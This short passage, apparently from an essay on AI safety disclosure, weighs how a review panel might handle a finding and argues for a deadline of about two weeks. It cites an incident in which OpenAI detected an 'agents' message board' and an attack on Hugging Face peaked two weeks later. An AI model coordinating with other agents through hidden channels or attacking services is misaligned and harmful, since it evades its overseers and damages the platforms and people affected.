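Besides publishing or staying silent, the panel could sometimes tell the builder privately, brief a government institute, or publish the conclusion without the technical details. Whatever it chooses, it should have a deadline of perhaps two weeks. Even that could be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI had its first clear sign of the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked exactly two weeks later.
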